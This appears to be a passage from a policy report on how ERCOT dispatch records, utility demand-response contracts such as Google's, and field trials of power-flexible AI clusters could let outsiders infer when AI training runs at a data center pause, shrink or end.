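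The files are easy to obtain. ERCOT's *Public Data API Release Notes* list the 60-day dispatch records among the data outsiders can download automatically. The same service offers historical files going back at least seven years. Grid Status, which maintains open-source software for grid data, provides a function for retrieving the dispatch records.

#### What the records leave out

ERCOT receives a load's readings every two seconds but posts only the one from each dispatch run, or about one in 150. If the campus paused for three minutes between two runs and then recovered, the public records would not show it.

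Section 3.2.5 does not list reactive power, breaker status or the operating plan. ERCOT could release operating plans through another report, so their absence from this list does not make them confidential.

Some rows have no dispatch instruction, because ERCOT posts one only when the load's status is ONL. Until NPRR1188 takes effect, a load that reports itself as unavailable while still using power will have rows that show consumption but no instruction. Agentic Infrastructure's *Dispatchable Loads* (2025), a developer's presentation to an ERCOT working group, gives this loophole as one reason ERCOT's planners do not rely on controllable loads, as they do on generators, to relieve overloaded lines. Even after the change, ERCOT will not post instructions for a load on hold, because its status will not be ONL.

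The records can also be wrong. Files for the operating days from December 5, 2025 to January 5, 2026 originally had blanks in place of controllable loads' dispatch instructions. ERCOT posted replacements on March 12, according to its notice to market participants, *M-B030626-02 60-Day SCED Disclosure Report* (2026). Someone still using the original files might conclude that ERCOT dispatched no controllable loads for a month.

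### Matching names to sites

The dispatch records identify a load by its resource name. None of the other fields gives an address or the owner's line of business.

ERCOT separately posts the name of the company that owns each resource. For loads that qualify for the five-minute dispatch, it also names the company that controls the resource, which the rules call the Decision Making Entity. An outsider could look for these names in company filings, building permits and local news. The search might be easy if the owner is a well-known firm and the resource is named after a nearby town, but it would be harder if the owner were a subsidiary that exists only to hold one site, or if the controlling company were an energy trader with many clients.

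One name can also cover many sites. An ERCOT explainer on demand response (2025) describes aggregate load resources, which are groups of small sites that take part in the market together. Each site can typically reduce its demand by less than 10 megawatts. These groups are unlikely to include a large training campus, but anyone counting sites would need to exclude them.

Even a certain match would show only where the load is and which companies are behind it. If a bitcoin miner replaced its machines with AI chips, the site could keep its resource name and report the same fields. An outsider would need other evidence, such as a company announcement, to know that the work had changed.

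### Who has registered

An outsider could count the registered controllable loads from ERCOT's postings. ERCOT names a controlling company only for load resources that qualify for dispatch, so the entries that name one should be the controllable loads. There appears to be no published count, and ERCOT has given its figures in megawatts rather than numbers of loads.

At a Texas Senate hearing, apparently in mid-2024, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said that cryptocurrency operations in the state used about 2,600 megawatts. Their owners had registered about 500 megawatts of that (about a fifth) as controllable load, and only 130 megawatts (about 5 percent of the total) were actively participating, according to CryptoSlate's *Texas wants to use bitcoin miners for grid stability*. These figures are more than two years old and cover only one industry.

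Other public reports give aggregate figures. The Independent Market Monitor for ERCOT's *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025) charts average consumption, bids and dispatch instructions from 2022 to 2024 for all controllable loads together. ERCOT also reports each year how many customers and megawatts have enrolled in demand response, without naming sites.

None of these sources identifies an AI data center among the controllable loads. The 60-day files may list one under a name that nobody has yet connected to it, but they contain no known example of an AI training site under five-minute dispatch.

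### Evidence from bitcoin miners

Bitcoin miners are the closest substitute. They run warehouses full of specialized computers that compete to earn new coins by adding entries to bitcoin's public ledger. They can stop and restart quickly, and they have reason to stop when electricity costs more than the coins they would earn are worth.

Researchers have studied cryptocurrency miners in Texas in some detail, but the studies below do not use the 60-day files to track individual registered loads. In *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids*, Menati, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used readings from ERCOT for 20 large flexible loads, taken every five minutes in 2021 and 2022. ERCOT allowed them to publish the data only by county. They had to correct readings with large spikes or negative values, and they dropped one county whose readings were all zero.

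From January 2021 to mid-October 2022, mining load had almost no correlation with the average price of power (−0.04). During two weeks of high demand in July 2022, the correlation was −0.52, so miners tended to use less when prices were higher. Menati and colleagues could not tell whether the miners were following orders or reacting to prices on their own. The dispatch instructions and bids in the 60-day files could help answer this, but only for sites registered as controllable loads.

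ERCOT staff found large differences between sites. *Integrating Large, Flexible Loads* (Springer, 2023), a presentation by ERCOT's manager of large-load integration, reports how often each of 18 unnamed loads cut its consumption during five-minute intervals with high prices from October 2022 to August 2023. The least responsive load did so in 37 percent of these intervals and the most responsive in 97 percent. The average was 74 percent, but only 66 percent when weighted by load size, because larger loads tended to respond less.

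Many of the loads seemed to respond more to transmission charges than to prices. In Texas, a large customer's transmission charges for the next year depend on how much power it uses during the system's peak in each of the four months from June to September. Nobody knows exactly when those peaks will come, so customers cut back whenever one looks likely. In those months, Springer's loads cut back in an average of 84 percent of high-price intervals, compared with 62 percent in the rest of the year. Anyone looking at a data center's power record should therefore check whether a drop on a summer afternoon coincided with a likely peak, because a company might pause its computing to save on next year's charges even if power was cheap.

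Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, separated the two motives using hourly totals of mining load in three large zones of the Texas grid in 2021 and 2022. Between noon and 7 p.m. in the summer months, when the peaks that set transmission charges are most likely, mining load was about 9 percent lower in 2021 and about 39 percent lower in 2022 than the model would otherwise predict.

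The study then measured how miners' response to electricity prices depended on hashprice, the revenue a miner can expect for a given amount of computing. When hashprice was at the 25th percentile, a 10 percent rise in the electricity price went with a drop in load of about 5 percent. At the median, the drop was about 3 percent, and at the 75th percentile there was almost none. These figures apply only above a threshold electricity price, below which miners ran close to full capacity. The threshold was higher when bitcoin mining was more profitable.

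Majumder could compare the cost of power with hashprice, a public estimate of what the computing was worth. AI training has no equivalent, so an outsider would have to guess what another day of training was worth to an AI company. The company's bids would help if its site were a controllable load. Without them, an analyst could not easily tell whether the site kept running through a price spike because its work was valuable or because its owner had already bought power at a fixed price.

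### Large loads outside dispatch

In October 2023, Springer told an industry meeting that the "overwhelming majority" of large loads did not take part in the five-minute dispatch. A load can take part only by becoming a controllable load resource, as Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, explains on its website. An ordinary data center buys its power without sending ERCOT a dispatchable bid, so it does not appear in the 60-day load records unless its owner registers it as another kind of load resource.

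Participation still seems to be low. In *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, ERCOT vice president Collins (2026) told ERCOT's board in June 2026 that ERCOT and the market monitor both wanted more cryptocurrency miners to become controllable loads. He also noted that the monitor's latest report had not focused on how miners' behavior outside the market affects prices. He suggested that a lack of data might be the reason and offered ERCOT's help. If the monitor is short of data on these loads, the public probably has even less.

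The missing loads are large enough to affect the grid. Springer counted 155 five-minute intervals in the first eight months of 2023 in which large loads changed their consumption by more than all the regulation reserve ERCOT had bought to correct small imbalances. On 27 days that year, at least 350 megawatts of large load stayed on while prices exceeded $500 per megawatt-hour.

Some loads that respond in emergencies are also outside dispatch. ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said some data centers and cryptocurrency miners voluntarily reduced their power use during a winter storm in January 2026 (Energy Connects, *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm*, 2026). If a site had not registered as a load resource, the 60-day files would not show how much power it cut or when.

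ERCOT's knowledge of these sites is incomplete. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists 3,700 megawatts of observed cryptocurrency load and 1,400 megawatts of data-center load as of February 2025. It also lists almost 24,000 megawatts of "unknown" demand in areas served by city-owned utilities and cooperatives that have not joined the state's competitive retail market. Data centers probably account for less than half of that demand, but the list does not give their share.

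*Engaging with Large Loads*, from ESIG, an association of grid specialists, explains that ERCOT has limited ability to analyze what happened when a large load suddenly drops off the grid, because large loads are not registered market participants. ERCOT relies on what owners send in reply to its requests for information.

The public files may later cover more data centers. In June 2026, Butler reported that ERCOT was tracking about 438 gigawatts of large loads seeking connection, about 89 percent of which were data centers. Many of these may never be built, but any that become provisional controllable loads will have to take part in dispatch, and ERCOT will post their records after 60 days.

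In the meantime, the state rule may give outsiders another way to estimate a data center's consumption. It requires ERCOT to release hourly estimates of the power flowing through transmission lines and transformers after 60 days, or sooner if ERCOT decides they are needed to explain an unexpected event. If a data center had a transformer to itself, the flow through that transformer would roughly match the site's consumption. But an outsider would have to know which transformer served the site, and would get only one figure an hour, with no bid or instruction to explain it.

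## Agreements and emergency programs that call on data centers to cut power

A data center can also agree to cut its power only on particular occasions and run without restriction the rest of the time. Google has signed several such agreements with utilities, and ERCOT runs similar programs. These arrangements produce fewer records than continuous dispatch, and fewer of those records are public. A utility knows when it asked for a reduction and can check the meter afterward, but it usually doesn't publish the request times or the meter readings.

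### How Google cuts power on request

In August 2025, Google announced demand response agreements with Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* describes them as the company's first to target machine-learning workloads. Google's earlier programs, with partners in Belgium and Taiwan, postponed less urgent jobs such as processing YouTube videos.

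Google then signed contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, a Michigan utility. Across its contracts, Google has committed to power reductions totaling 1 gigawatt, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). In return, the utilities connect Google's new sites sooner, according to E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*.

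Google has described how it responded to requests to cut power before it included machine learning workloads. When the utility sent an alert about an expected shortage, Google's planning software calculated hourly limits on non-urgent computing at the affected data centers. The software postponed some jobs until the event ended and sent others to data centers on a different grid.

The utility can help Google prepare by telling it how many events to expect in a typical summer, how long they last and at what hours they usually happen. Google uses these figures to estimate how much power it could cut and how many events it could handle in a season, according to Latitude Media.

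Most of the information in this process flows from the utility to Google. Google's hourly limits would be valuable to anyone studying its computing, because they show how much work it planned to hold back at each site. But the limits are instructions to Google's own systems, and the utility does not need them because it can run the program by sending an alert and reading a meter.

Google has also not said how much of the machine-learning work it cuts is training. Machine learning also includes inference, and Terrell says only that Google limits or shifts "a portion" of this work. Training is easier to postpone, so it probably makes up much of the reduction. Still, a drop in power during one of these events would not prove that a training run had paused.

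#### The Omaha events

Google tested the approach with the Omaha Public Power District, a Nebraska utility, by reducing the power used by machine learning during three grid events in 2024. Latitude Media describes these events as emergencies. ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids* links the Omaha work to Winter Storm Gerri, which hit the Midwest.

Google calls this work a successful demonstration, and it shows that the company could cut the power used for machine learning while a grid was under strain. Google's announcement does not give the size, duration, or measurement baseline of the reductions. An outsider with a power record for the site could look for a drop during the storm, but would not know how large a drop to expect.

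### What the contract filings make public

Some states require utilities to get approval for special contracts with large customers, and the filings are the best public source on Google's agreements. They contain much more information about who pays for new power plants than about how Google will cut its consumption.

#### Indiana

In July 2025, I&M asked the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission to approve its contract for Google's Fort Wayne data center. The commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026), which approved the contract on April 29, describes two demand response programs.

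The first program is designed around what Google can do at the site. The contract sets when I&M can call for reductions, how much notice it must give, the limits on interruptions and the penalties if Google falls short. Google gets an easier compliance standard during the first year. The second program covers emergencies in PJM, the regional grid that includes I&M's territory. I&M calls those reductions too, and Google may not join anyone else's demand response program, so I&M should have a complete record of the site's events.

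The public cannot see how much notice Google gets, how often I&M can interrupt it or how large the reductions must be. An engineer testifying for the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, objected that I&M had redacted every detail of the demand response obligations, along with the size of the data center and the length of the contract. I&M later released some more of the text. The coalition, the state's consumer advocate and the commission received the full contract confidentially.

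The engineer did say that the required reduction is only a small percentage of the site's load. If so, a reduction at Fort Wayne might be hard to pick out in a power record for anyone who doesn't know when I&M asked for it. Suppose a 500-megawatt site had to cut its use by 5 percent. A few jobs finishing or cooler weather could easily cause the same 25-megawatt drop.

The commission requires I&M to justify its demand response costs in later filings. I&M has agreed to report how many times it curtailed Google and for how many hours, but only confidentially. The coalition also wanted an annual public summary, which I&M opposed and the commission did not require.

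The commission was not convinced that all this secrecy was justified, because I&M had not explained how disclosure would harm Google or discourage other customers from signing similar contracts. It opened a separate proceeding to decide whether the size of the load, the details of the demand response and Google's performance during events should be public. The information stays confidential until it rules. A ruling for disclosure could give outsiders their first official record of how an AI company responded to a utility's requests at a known site.

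#### Minnesota

Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026) includes its contract for a Google data center in Hermantown. Under the contract, Google will provide a growing amount of demand response to help the utility meet the capacity requirements of MISO, the regional grid operator. The utility redacted the starting year, the number of megawatts and the deadline for reaching the full amount.

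Google and the utility may not have settled other terms yet. Google can either reduce its own demand under "mutually defined operational parameters" or offer another product that earns the same capacity credit from MISO. The utility also redacted how many years the two companies have to choose. If they choose the second option, Google might meet its obligation without slowing any computers in Hermantown.

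The contract gives more detail about metering. Google's monthly bill depends partly on its measured demand, its average power during the 15-minute period of highest use that month. The utility needs readings for the whole month to find that period. An hour-long pause in training would be clear in those readings but not in the billed figure. If the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus ran at full power for one day and then stopped training for the rest of the month, its measured demand would still be 300 megawatts.

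The charge for capacity may not reveal even a month without training. Google must pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted capacity, whether or not it uses it. On those terms, the hypothetical campus would pay for 240 megawatts in a month when its demand never rose above 100. The energy use on the bill would still fall, so the utility would know that something had changed.

Each year, Google must also give the utility a confidential forecast of its peak demand in every month of the next five years. The forecasts might show when Google expects to fill a new building with chips, but a site that is always busy would have much the same monthly peaks whatever it was computing.

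The utility can ask Google up to three times a year for more information about its near-term electricity use, but Google only has to make "reasonable efforts" to answer. These requests are probably the utility's best opportunity to learn about a large training run in advance, although Google could give a figure in megawatts without explaining what the power is for. The utility describes these arrangements in its petition but redacted the matching paragraph of the contract.

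Before the site opens, Google will provide a non-binding schedule of equipment tests that may briefly need a lot of power. Anyone studying the site's early power readings would want that schedule, because a test of thousands of servers at full load could look like a short training run.

The public version of the demand response paragraph does not require live telemetry or a schedule of computing jobs. The companies could add either when they agree on the operating terms.

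The contract still needed approval from the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Data Centers* page lists customers' demand estimates among the details that utilities may be able to keep secret.

 The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Notice of Comment Period* (2026) gave the public and other parties until August 28 to comment on the contract.

#### Arkansas, Michigan and the Tennessee Valley

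In Arkansas, Entergy (2026) describes its arrangement with Google as a program to reduce data-center power use during peak hours, but does not give the notice period, the number of events or the method of measurement. Entergy Arkansas says the state's utility regulator and attorney general can see the contract, but newspapers cannot.

Some details still became public after a resident obtained documents from the regulator through a public records request. Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026) reported that service to the West Memphis site will begin in February 2027 and grow to 600 megawatts by October 2029. Like a commissioning plan in Texas, this schedule sets an upper limit on the size of a training run on grid power but doesn't show when one will start.

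Google's planned 1-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township, Michigan, would provide 350 megawatts of demand response, a spokesperson told Latitude Media. A reduction of that size would be obvious in almost any power record.

The two Michigan contracts are public only in redacted form, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal* (2026). The attorney general could examine them more closely because the regulator held a contested case, in which the parties can request documents and question witnesses. Her testimony focused on minimum charges, exit fees and the risk that other customers would pay the costs.

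Allnutt (2026) reported on October 1, in *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*, that Michigan's regulator had approved the contracts. The attorney general challenged the approval at the end of the month, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE's Google Data Center Contracts* (2026).

Even less is public about the TVA agreement. A TVA manager quoted by the American Public Power Association said demand response helps protect the system on days of peak use, but did not describe the terms for Google.

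### A different arrangement for another large data center

DTE also has contracts to supply a 1.4-gigawatt data center in Saline Township, Michigan, for an Oracle subsidiary. Michigan's regulator approved them in late 2025 without a contested hearing, so outside parties had less opportunity to examine the terms than in the Google case.

The regulator told DTE to change its emergency procedures so that it would disconnect this data center before other customers, according to T&D World's *Michigan Regulators Approve DTE Data Center Power Contracts with Added Ratepayer Protections*. Disconnection is a compulsory last resort, whereas Google has agreed to reduce its demand before the grid reaches that point.

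A program used only in emergencies may never produce a record of data centers cutting power. Michigan's regulator says no generation shortage has forced the state to disconnect customers since MISO's energy market began. Utilities are more likely to use Google's contracts regularly, since they can call on them to manage ordinary peaks in demand.

### Event-based programs in Texas

ERCOT has several programs for loads that do not follow its five-minute dispatch. They differ in what triggers a reduction and in whether the load has to register, which affects how much anyone can learn from the records.

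#### Loads that sell reserves

When ERCOT needs the reserves that non-controllable load resources have sold it, an operator enters the total reduction required, such as 500 megawatts. Software then sends particular loads electronic instructions, each with a time stamp and an amount in megawatts. Each load must stay at the lower level until ERCOT recalls it.

If a training campus had a relay that switched it off at low grid frequency, its power draw could fall almost instantly without any instruction. In a record of consumption alone, the drop would look much like a crashed training run. The grid's frequency at that moment would help explain the drop, as would the relay and breaker readings that the load sends to ERCOT.

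ERCOT prepares monthly reports on whether these loads performed as required. Pataray describes one report that lists a pass or fail for each scheduling entity in each event, and another that gives each entity the results for its own loads.

#### Emergency Response Service and voluntary early curtailment

ERCOT uses two other programs when its reserves run short. It monitors physical responsive capability, the capacity that can respond immediately if a large power plant fails.

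Under the voluntary early curtailment program, ERCOT will tell loads to reduce their demand if this capacity falls below 3,100 megawatts and cannot recover within 30 minutes. The loads then have up to 30 minutes to comply. They must register with ERCOT and receive instructions through a scheduling entity. In June 2026, Butler reported that ERCOT had not yet put the necessary systems in place.

ERCOT can call on its Emergency Response Service when the same measure falls below 3,000 megawatts. It buys this service one season at a time. Loads that provide it do not have to register as load resources, so a data center that took part only in this service would not appear in ERCOT's 60-day files, even if it cut its demand by hundreds of megawatts.

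Outsiders can use these thresholds to help judge why a data center's power use fell. If ERCOT had ample reserves at the time, neither program is likely to be the cause. An emergency request is a plausible explanation if reserves were below 3,000 megawatts, although the data center might not be enrolled.

#### Compulsory curtailment under Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6, a Texas law passed in 2025, gives ERCOT more control over large loads in emergencies. ERCOT is building the Large Load Curtailment Manager to send these loads instructions. Butler said ERCOT hoped to have a basic version by June 2026 if the market rules were approved in time, but that ERCOT had not settled how far ahead the tool would look or exactly what would trigger an instruction.

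The first version focuses on data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. Later versions would add loads in the voluntary early curtailment program and sites whose backup generators can cover at least half their demand. They might also include loads that affect the stability of the transmission system.

An instruction from this system would explain why a site drew less power from the grid, but a site with enough backup generation could comply and keep training.

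Texas applied similar conditions to one project in July 2026, when regulators approved an AI data center next to a wind farm. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reported that the site must cut its power use quickly during grid emergencies and faces limits on joining demand response programs. Its largest reductions may therefore come from emergency orders, and a list of demand response events could miss them.

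#### Who receives the data

The table compares the information that these arrangements produce, where the details are public.

| Arrangement | Data | Interval | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Minnesota Power | Metered demand | 15 minutes | Minnesota Power |
| Google and Minnesota Power | Forecast of monthly peaks for five years | Yearly | Minnesota Power |
| Google and I&M | Number and hours of curtailments | With I&M's cost filings | Indiana's regulator, confidentially |
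| ERCOT non-controllable load | Consumption, limits, availability and relay status | 2 seconds | ERCOT, through the scheduling entity |
| ERCOT non-controllable load | Pass or fail for each event | Monthly | Scheduling entity |

The fastest readings in the table come from loads that sell reserves, because ERCOT needs to know at every moment how much reserve it can call on. A utility that wants lower demand for a few hours on a hot afternoon can use much slower readings.

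### Measuring a reduction against a baseline

A worked example shows how ERCOT's five-minute baseline and its 95 to 150 percent band apply to a non-controllable load.

Suppose the invented 300-megawatt campus sells reserves as a non-controllable load. At 2 p.m., ERCOT tells it to cut demand by 100 megawatts. Its average demand over each of the previous five minutes was 298, 301, 299, 300 and 297 megawatts.

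*Baseline = (298 + 301 + 299 + 300 + 297) ÷ 5 = 299 MW*

To pass, the campus must reduce its demand by more than 95 megawatts but less than 150, which would bring its consumption to between 149 and 204 megawatts. If consumption falls to 195 megawatts, the reduction is 104 megawatts, or 104 percent of the amount requested, and the campus passes.

The campus uses 200 megawatts for training, so stopping all of it would deliver 200 percent of the requested reduction, which is over the upper limit and would fail the test. The company would have to pause about half of its training or slow all of it down, and the meter reading would be the same either way.

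A short baseline uses only recent data, so it does not depend on what the campus was doing yesterday, when it may have been running a different job. But it can give odd results if the campus's power changes just before the instruction.

Suppose the whole 200-megawatt training run crashes shortly before 2 p.m., and the company does nothing in response to ERCOT's instruction. The crash cuts consumption from 300 megawatts to 100.

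| Time of crash (invented) | Baseline | Measured reduction | Share of request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:50 p.m. | 100 MW | 0 MW | 0% | Fail |
| 1:58 p.m. | 220 MW | 120 MW | 120% | Pass |
| 1:59 p.m. | 260 MW | 160 MW | 160% | Fail |

In the middle case, ERCOT would record a successful response even though the company had not responded. A report containing only "pass" would hide this mistake, but readings from before 2 p.m. would show that the power fell two minutes before the instruction.

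Even a recent baseline cannot account for a training run that was due to finish during the event, because only the company's own job schedule could show its timing.

### What an event record shows

An outsider who had the instruction, the power readings and the time the grid operator ended the event could work out how much the site cut its demand, how quickly and for how long.

Suppose the invented campus produces this record after ERCOT asks for a 100-megawatt reduction:

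| Time (invented) | What happens | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | ERCOT sends the instruction | 299 MW |
| 2:02 p.m. | Power begins to fall | 299 MW |
| 2:08 p.m. | Power reaches its lower level | 195 MW |
| 4:30 p.m. | ERCOT ends the event | 195 MW |
| 4:50 p.m. | Power returns to its earlier level | 299 MW |

The campus cut its power by 104 megawatts. It took two minutes to begin and six more to finish, and during those six minutes its power fell by about 17 megawatts a minute. It stayed at the lower level for 2 hours and 22 minutes, then took 20 minutes to recover.

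The company might have spent the two-minute delay saving a checkpoint or waiting for someone to approve the reduction. The slow recovery might mean that the company restarted its jobs in stages or gave the chips different work. An analyst would need records of both the jobs and the power to tell which explanations are correct, and some field trials have collected both.

A load's behavior after the event can reveal more than the reduction itself. Under ERCOT's older rules, a non-controllable load had three hours to return to service after a recall. ERCOT has removed that requirement, but a load that stays down must cover any remaining reserve obligation another way. If the campus remained at 195 megawatts until the next morning, the instruction would explain only the first part of the drop. The job might have ended during the event, or the company might have moved it elsewhere.

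Less detailed records support fewer conclusions. Suppose I&M's filings eventually showed that it had curtailed a data center four times in three months, for a total of 14 hours. An outsider would need the dates to match the events to drops in a power record, and the size of each reduction to tell how much computing the data center had lost.

Those totals could still help someone estimate how much computation a training run had used. A 90-day run takes 2,160 hours. Even if every event had stopped the run completely, the 14 lost hours would be about 0.6 percent of that time, far less than the likely error in an estimate of how many chips were busy. An overseer making this estimate could ignore the curtailments and focus on finding out when the run began and ended.

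## Field trials of AI computing clusters that reduce power on request

Field trials can link a drop in power to the jobs that slowed down, because the teams that run them log both together. The best-documented trials took place in Phoenix in May 2025 and in London that December. Both used Conductor, control software from the startup Emerald AI, whose staff also wrote most of the published accounts. The company has an interest in good results, although utilities and grid companies set the targets.

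### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in an Oracle cloud data center. Each chip has a design limit of about 400 watts, so together they could draw about 100 kilowatts. The invented 300-megawatt campus uses roughly 3,000 times as much.

The team ran four mixes of pre-training (training a model from scratch), fine-tuning and inference jobs. It placed each job in a tier according to how much delay the user would accept. The strictest tier, Flex 0, allowed no slowdown. The other three allowed a job's average speed over three to six hours to fall by up to 10, 25 or 50 percent. Pre-training was always in the loosest tier, and in three of the four mixes all inference was in the strictest.

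Conductor had three ways to reduce power:

- **Capping** sets a power limit on a chip, which lowers its clock speed to stay within the limit. It takes effect almost at once, and light caps cost little speed. At middling caps, pre-training slowed down more than fine-tuning or inference did.
- **Pausing** stops a job until later. A training job saves a checkpoint first.
- **Resizing** moves a job onto fewer chips, which also requires a checkpoint.

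Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped design the test. For three hours, the cluster had to use 25 percent less power than its average, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. Afterward, it had to stay below its earlier level so that postponed work did not cause a new surge. The team used forecasts of demand on each utility's grid to time the cuts for the peaks on May 1 and May 3. The grid signal was therefore a forecast and a preset target, not a live order from a control room.

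The cluster met the target both times. Conductor paused and resized jobs on May 1 and capped and paused them on May 3, but a power meter would have recorded much the same three-hour dip on both days.

The team ran 33 experiments with a total of 212 jobs. One experiment re-enacted a 2020 emergency in California, and the cluster cut its power use by 15 percent and then another 10. No job slowed down by more than its tier allowed, though the loosest tier allowed a job to lose half its speed for hours.

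Colangelo and colleagues also measured power at the chips instead of at a utility meter. If chips made up three-quarters of a site's load and the rest of the load stayed constant, a 25 percent cut at the chips would be about a 19 percent cut at the meter.

### The London trial

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder, five-day test on a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips run by the cloud company Nebius. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes the trial more fully. A scheduler picked jobs at random and started a new one whenever chips came free. In most of the experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour. Conductor received no advance information about which jobs would run or when they would start and finish.

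Most of the jobs fine-tuned openly available language models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also mention batch inference, in which a model works through many requests with nobody waiting for each answer. Neither account lists a live service among the jobs, so the trial is weak evidence that Conductor can protect one.

This time the grid partners sent live instructions. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, entered events into an online portal, choosing the notice period, percentage reduction, time allowed for ramping down and up, and duration of each. They sent 22 events with more than 200 separate power targets, and some came with no notice.

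Conductor responded by capping chips and by pausing or delaying low-priority jobs. In a test based on a lightning strike that knocked out British power plants in 2019, the cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. It took about a minute to meet a surprise request for a 40 percent cut. The partners also asked for cuts of 10 to 40 percent lasting between two and ten hours. During a ten-hour cut, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 percent of their normal performance. In another test, the cluster followed a signal that changed every five minutes, as ERCOT's dispatch instructions do.

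The cluster met every target. For anyone reading power records, the most useful result is that traces of individual jobs show them starting and finishing while the grid partners were sending instructions, without pushing total power off target. When one job ends, a controller can loosen the power caps on the others or let a new job start, and the total may hardly change. A curtailment event can therefore hide the end of a training run that would have been visible on an ordinary day.

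This probably works less well for the largest runs. The London cluster had dozens of small jobs to shift power between. If a single run fills two-thirds of a campus, there may not be enough other work to use the power when that run ends. There are also fewer ways to slow such a run, because its chips work in lockstep and capping a few of them delays the rest.

### Larger sites

By April 2026, Emerald AI and Nvidia had completed five demonstrations, according to Silicon Valley Power (2026), the city-owned utility in Santa Clara, California. Those with published sizes used between 80 and 256 chips at each site. The fifth was in Hillsboro, Oregon, and used 144 chips. Emerald AI says a utility dispatched the cluster directly in real time. *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*, a company release published by Latitude Media, identifies the utility as Portland General Electric.

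In another demonstration, Williams and colleagues moved work between cities. They ran the same inference service on two 60-kilowatt clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, with software generating requests in place of real users. They reduced the power available in Ashburn over 15 minutes and held it down for three hours. A load balancer sent about 10 percent of the traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. In Ashburn, the average wait for the start of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds.

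Silicon Valley Power is running a pilot at a multi-megawatt data center where Nvidia runs AI workloads. Aurora, a 96-megawatt data center in Virginia, is the first site designed around the software. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) calls it the software's first commercial rollout. Emerald AI's slides list about 25,000 chips for Aurora. In June 2026, the World Economic Forum (2026) still expected it to open later that year. There appear to be no published results from either site.

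The evidence from large facilities is incomplete in other ways. Google's Omaha events took place at working data centers, but Google did not publish the size of the cuts. Verrus, a data-center company, and a US national laboratory used a 70-megawatt testbed, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, but they tested what equipment other than AI chips could contribute.

Scaling up to 100 megawatts is harder because the software has to coordinate cooling and electrical equipment across thousands of chips, as Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius acknowledge. The trials show that the control method works on small clusters, but the hypothetical campus could be slower or less precise.

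### Job data and grid data

Each trial produced one set of data inside the cluster and a much smaller set that passed between the cluster and the grid.

| Trial | Data inside the cluster | Information from the grid side |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Each job's type, tier, chips, speed and power; whether it was running | Target and ramp times set in advance; forecasts of grid demand |
| London | Job priorities; chip power every few seconds; rack power every 20 seconds or every minute | Notice, percentage reduction, ramp times and duration |
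| Santa Clara pilot | Which workloads are flexible and how much power they use | Reduction needed, in megawatts |

An analyst with the data in the middle column could tell which training job paused, when, and how much progress it lost. The Phoenix team had measured in advance how a power cap affected each job's speed. In London, Conductor gradually built a library of "power signatures" for different kinds of job.

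A real program would normally get only the grid-side information and the site's power readings. In Santa Clara, the utility's operators send a signal for the reduction they need, and software on the data center's side decides which workloads to slow down. Emerald's software has no direct connection to the utility's equipment, according to The Silicon Valley Voice's *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*. ERCOT's standard fields also leave out information about jobs.

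In the London trial, National Grid and EPRI sent some surprise events without knowing anything about the jobs, but they later co-authored a report that includes the job traces. This access was a condition of the joint research, and a utility would not have it in ordinary operation.

Utilities may ask for better power data as these programs grow. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) argues that entry requirements for grid services should cover how detailed the telemetry is, how the baseline works and how operators score performance. A site could meet these requirements with power readings alone. EPRI is also developing Flex MOSAIC, a common way to describe the flexibility of large loads. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* calls it "technology neutral", so a site could describe what it can deliver without saying whether the reduction in power comes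 from training.

In *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated data centers that offered the same power reduction but contributed different amounts to the reliability of the power supply. Sites with longer deadlines for postponed work contributed more because they had more choice about when to catch up. The study suggests that planners should assess these deadlines as well as the megawatts offered. A utility that did so would learn something about how urgent a site's work was, but still not whether that work was training.

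The software supplier may have the most complete record of how data centers respond to requests to reduce power. In Santa Clara, the utility plans to use Emerald's software to manage and dispatch flexible data centers, while Emerald's Conductor controls the workloads inside them. Depending on the contracts, Emerald could hold both the utility's instructions and the list of jobs that slowed down in response.

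### Inferring the workload from the depth of a cut

An outsider with only the power record might still try to infer what a site was running. If data centers slow training and batch work first and protect services with users waiting, a deep cut suggests that the site was running a lot of work that could wait. On that assumption, if the hypothetical campus's power use fell from 300 megawatts to 150 on request, at least 150 megawatts would have been going to deferrable work.

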